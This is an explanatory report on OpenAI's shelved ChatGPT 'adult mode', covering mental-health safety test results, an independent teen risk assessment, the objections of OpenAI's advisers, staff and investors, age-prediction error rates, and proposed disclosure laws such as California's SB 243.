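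Later results are mixed. OpenAI said in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had scored higher on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. By August 2026 it was also testing with simulated users, who respond to the model and keep pushing over a long conversation, which tests for slow-building delusions better than a fixed script does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 98.1% of its messages on mental health and 96.1% on emotional reliance, roughly level with the previous model. On self-harm, compliance fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so failures roughly tripled. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no increase in undesirable answers in live experiments, but gave no rates.

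That August card was also the first to include separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including emotional reliance, sexual content and self-harm. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the 7 October card, also has a section on users under 18.

Small differences between models on these tests mean little. Emotional-reliance scores for under-18s in the August card ranged from 0.921 to 0.944 across five models, and OpenAI found no statistically significant differences. A larger drop would be a warning about how a model handles hard cases, but it would not show how many teenagers receive bad answers. The scores can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October, three weeks after the previous card.

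An independent test produced less reassuring results than OpenAI's own. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports on more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but after the launch it failed to direct a teenager to crisis help in more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should have. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.987 on OpenAI's own self-harm test for under-18s that August. Both results can be right, because OpenAI checks whether an answer breaks its rules, and an answer can follow those rules without directing a suicidal teenager to help.

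In September 2026, OpenAI made it easier for others to check its models' answers by releasing MentalHealthBench, an open set of realistic mental-health conversations developed with more than 80 licensed experts. It covers everyday problems as well as emergencies, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already includes it alongside the simulated conversations. Researchers elsewhere can now run the same test on any chatbot they can use, but they still cannot count the people who are in trouble on ChatGPT.

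## How did people respond, and what happened to the erotica plan?

Campaigners took up Adler's op-ed within days. OpenAI does not appear to have answered it in public, and no named critic seems to have published a rebuttal. The main counter-argument is still the one Altman made before the op-ed, about the freedom of adults who are well. OpenAI delayed adult mode twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after objections from its advisers, staff and investors.

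### Who took up the op-ed

In *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough*, the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology, used Adler's article to argue for product liability, the legal principle that makers must pay for harm caused by their defective products. The center credits that principle with making cars, food and medicine safer.

Unlike the reports Adler wanted, a liability claim requires someone who has already been harmed to convince a court that the chatbot was to blame, which is hard when so many users were unwell before they used it. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to test a product before release. With reports alone, a company could publish honest figures on rising harm every quarter without changing anything.

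Fight the New Drug's *New York Times Op-Ed Reveals Risks of X-Rated AI* (2025) used Adler's critique to support the group's campaign against pornography. It describes AI erotica as "personalized pornography that talks back", which could addict lonely people and change what users expect from sex and love. It repeats Adler's account of the 2021 ban, including his point that the team did not want to police morals, but leaves out his statement that erotica isn't bad in itself. Their arguments differ on this point. Good evidence that vulnerable users were safe would answer Adler's objection but not Fight the New Drug's, because the group thinks the product would harm healthy people too.

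Concerned Women for America's *OpenAI Has Not Mitigated Mental Health Harms* begins with much the same complaint as Adler's, though it does not mention him. It says OpenAI's new protections were too recent for anyone to know whether they worked. The group then raises concerns about loneliness, marriage and falling birth rates, which would remain even if ChatGPT's safeguards worked perfectly.

### The delays

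OpenAI missed its December date. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told reporters that month that adult mode would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 and that the company first wanted to improve its age prediction, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. That reason concerned children and did not address the vulnerable adults Adler had written about.

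In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction worldwide and briefed its wellbeing council on adult mode. *The Wall Street Journal* published the fullest account of that briefing in March. According to the summary in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, all eight council members opposed the plan. They warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way to access it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that the *Journal*'s sources described the members as "unanimous—and furious" that the company was going ahead anyway.

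The advisors' warning was expert opinion, not new data, and it reached the public through unnamed sources. It still matters because OpenAI had chosen the advisors for their knowledge of technology and mental health, and they shared Adler's worry about attachment. But they could only advise, and OpenAI kept working on the feature. The *Journal* also reported that Altman had announced the plan in October without warning employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. That fits poorly with the confidence of Altman's post, though it doesn't prove that nobody had reviewed the plan's safety.

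That January, OpenAI also dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, after a leave of absence. Unnamed sources said she had opposed adult mode. The *Journal* broke this story too. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, OpenAI told Beiermeister it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". The timing alone cannot show that OpenAI punished her for her views, and the published accounts contain little beyond these competing statements.

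OpenAI delayed adult mode for a second time in early March. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* credits the news to Alex Heath's newsletter, *Sources*. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent, personal and "proactive". In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, the spokesperson added that the company still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

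Some of those priorities could also affect how attached users become to the chatbot. OpenAI's tests of the more conversational GPT-5.1 had found slightly worse results on emotional reliance, so postponing erotica did not remove the risk that worried Adler. An opinion article in The Next Web (2026) argued that adult mode "was never really about erotica" and that OpenAI was building a chatbot that feels like a relationship. That goes too far, since changing a chatbot's personality can also make it less likely to encourage attachment.

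### Why OpenAI shelved adult mode

By 26 March the *Financial Times* had reported that adult mode was on hold indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this to the newspaper, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The *Financial Times* and the *Journal* reported five reasons for the hold, most of them from unnamed sources.

Emotional dependence is the concern closest to Adler's argument. Besides the council's warning, the *Journal* reported that employees had raised the risks of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. One former senior employee gave the project as a main reason for leaving and said, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family" (*OpenAI shelves adult mode chatbot amid ethical concerns, strategic turn*).

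Errors in age prediction were easier to measure. The *Journal* reported that the software had at one point classified 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have let about 12 million minors past the age check, though the figure doesn't estimate how many would have sought out erotica. Even a 1% error rate would have let a million through. OpenAI told the *Journal* that its software met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

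The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10%, but for users in general, so the two figures can both be right. Misjudging 10% of 800 million weekly users would mean 80 million mistakes. Subtracting the 12 million minors the software passed as adults leaves 68 million adults it took for minors.

OpenAI chooses how much doubt to accept before treating someone as an adult. A stricter setting usually keeps out more teenagers but also locks out more adults, who may then have to show identification. The policy of treating adults like adults therefore depended on software that would often fail to identify them as adults.

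Engineers also struggled to keep illegal material out. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and had to retrain them to write it. The Next Web reports that when engineers used datasets that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also had trouble reliably blocking non-consensual scenarios and child sexual abuse material. Latitude had a similar problem with AI Dungeon five years earlier, when it traced some of the game's worst stories to the text it had used for extra training. OpenAI had planned to limit the first version to text, with no erotic images, voice or video, but this would not have kept illegal material out of the text.

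Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to the *Journal*. But two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". By then, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, and that same week it listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

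Finally, OpenAI wanted to concentrate on coding assistants and a single "super app" built around ChatGPT. It closed its video app Sora in the same week, and executives were dismissing such projects as "side quests".

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each reason mattered. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but that is the outlet's interpretation. If it is right, OpenAI might revive the plan if erotica looked more profitable, even with the questions about attachment unresolved.

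### What OpenAI said in March

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that, before deciding on a launch, it wanted long-term research into how explicit chats and emotional attachment affect people. It also acknowledged a lack of "empirical evidence". When the news agency AFP asked for comment, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add", according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

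In its March statement, OpenAI did not withdraw Altman's October claim that it had mitigated the serious mental-health issues. ChatGPT may well have been answering people in crisis better, as OpenAI's tests suggested. But Altman had treated those improvements as grounds for allowing erotica, and five months later OpenAI said it still needed to find out how erotic conversations affect people. Its position on this point had become close to Adler's.

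OpenAI had not accepted the rest of what Adler asked for. Its statement gave no date for the research, no promise to publish it and no indication of what result would allow a launch. The research is also hard to do on a product that refuses to write erotica. OpenAI could study people who already use other companies' romantic chatbots, or run a small trial with consenting adults whom clinicians follow for months. The trial would produce better evidence about ChatGPT, but it would expose some participants to the risk being studied.

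No news report on the delays or the shelving credits Adler's op-ed with any influence. Its main argument resembles the council's, but OpenAI's advisers and staff had their own expertise and could have reached the same view without him. The op-ed may have made the plan look riskier to investors, but no source reports that it did.

### Where the plan stood in late 2026

Adult mode still had no launch date on 6 September 2026, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The article described it as postponed rather than cancelled, and said ChatGPT could still refuse requests for explicit sexual material. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a date since. In March, the *Financial Times* had reported that people inside the company had discussed scrapping the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors,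 investors, and employees raise red flags*.

OpenAI has meanwhile placed tighter limits on ChatGPT for teenagers. In August 2026, it began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which is not supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). These rules cover more than sexual content, so OpenAI seems to accept that a chatbot can encourage attachment without writing anything explicit. Adults who are prone to such attachment do not get this version unless the software misidentifies them as under 18.

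### Laws that could require disclosure

When Adler called for regular reports, California had already passed a law that would require some. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, the day before Altman's post. As signed, it requires companies that run companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, starting on 1 July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office must publish the data. The law defines companion chatbots broadly, covering systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, so ChatGPT may well be included.

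This would give the public a mandatory yearly figure, but not the one Adler wanted. As with OpenAI's prevalence figures, a rise in referrals could mean that more users were in danger or that the software had become better at detecting them. A company with a poor detector could report the fewest referrals. The law also does not require figures on psychosis, mania or emotional reliance, which OpenAI estimated voluntarily in October 2025.

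On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have required safeguards for minors who use companion chatbots. Altman's announcement followed less than 24 hours later, as Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office pointed out in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025).

The GUARD Act, a federal bill, also focuses on children. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 28 October 2025, the day Adler's article appeared. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbot companies verify users' ages, and require chatbots to tell users that they are not human. It would not make companies publish how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis, so it would do little to answer Adler's question about adults.

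Regulators can also demand information without a new law. The Star reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into how chatbots from OpenAI and several other companies may affect children and teenagers. Such an inquiry can obtain internal data that outside researchers cannot, but the commission does not have to publish all of it.

The proposal closest to Adler's came in the April opinion article in The Next Web. It called for mandatory assessments of the effect on mental health before any company offers AI intimacy on a large scale. The evidence would then come before the launch, as Adler wanted. Neither he nor the article said how much risk is acceptable, so lawmakers would still have to decide that.
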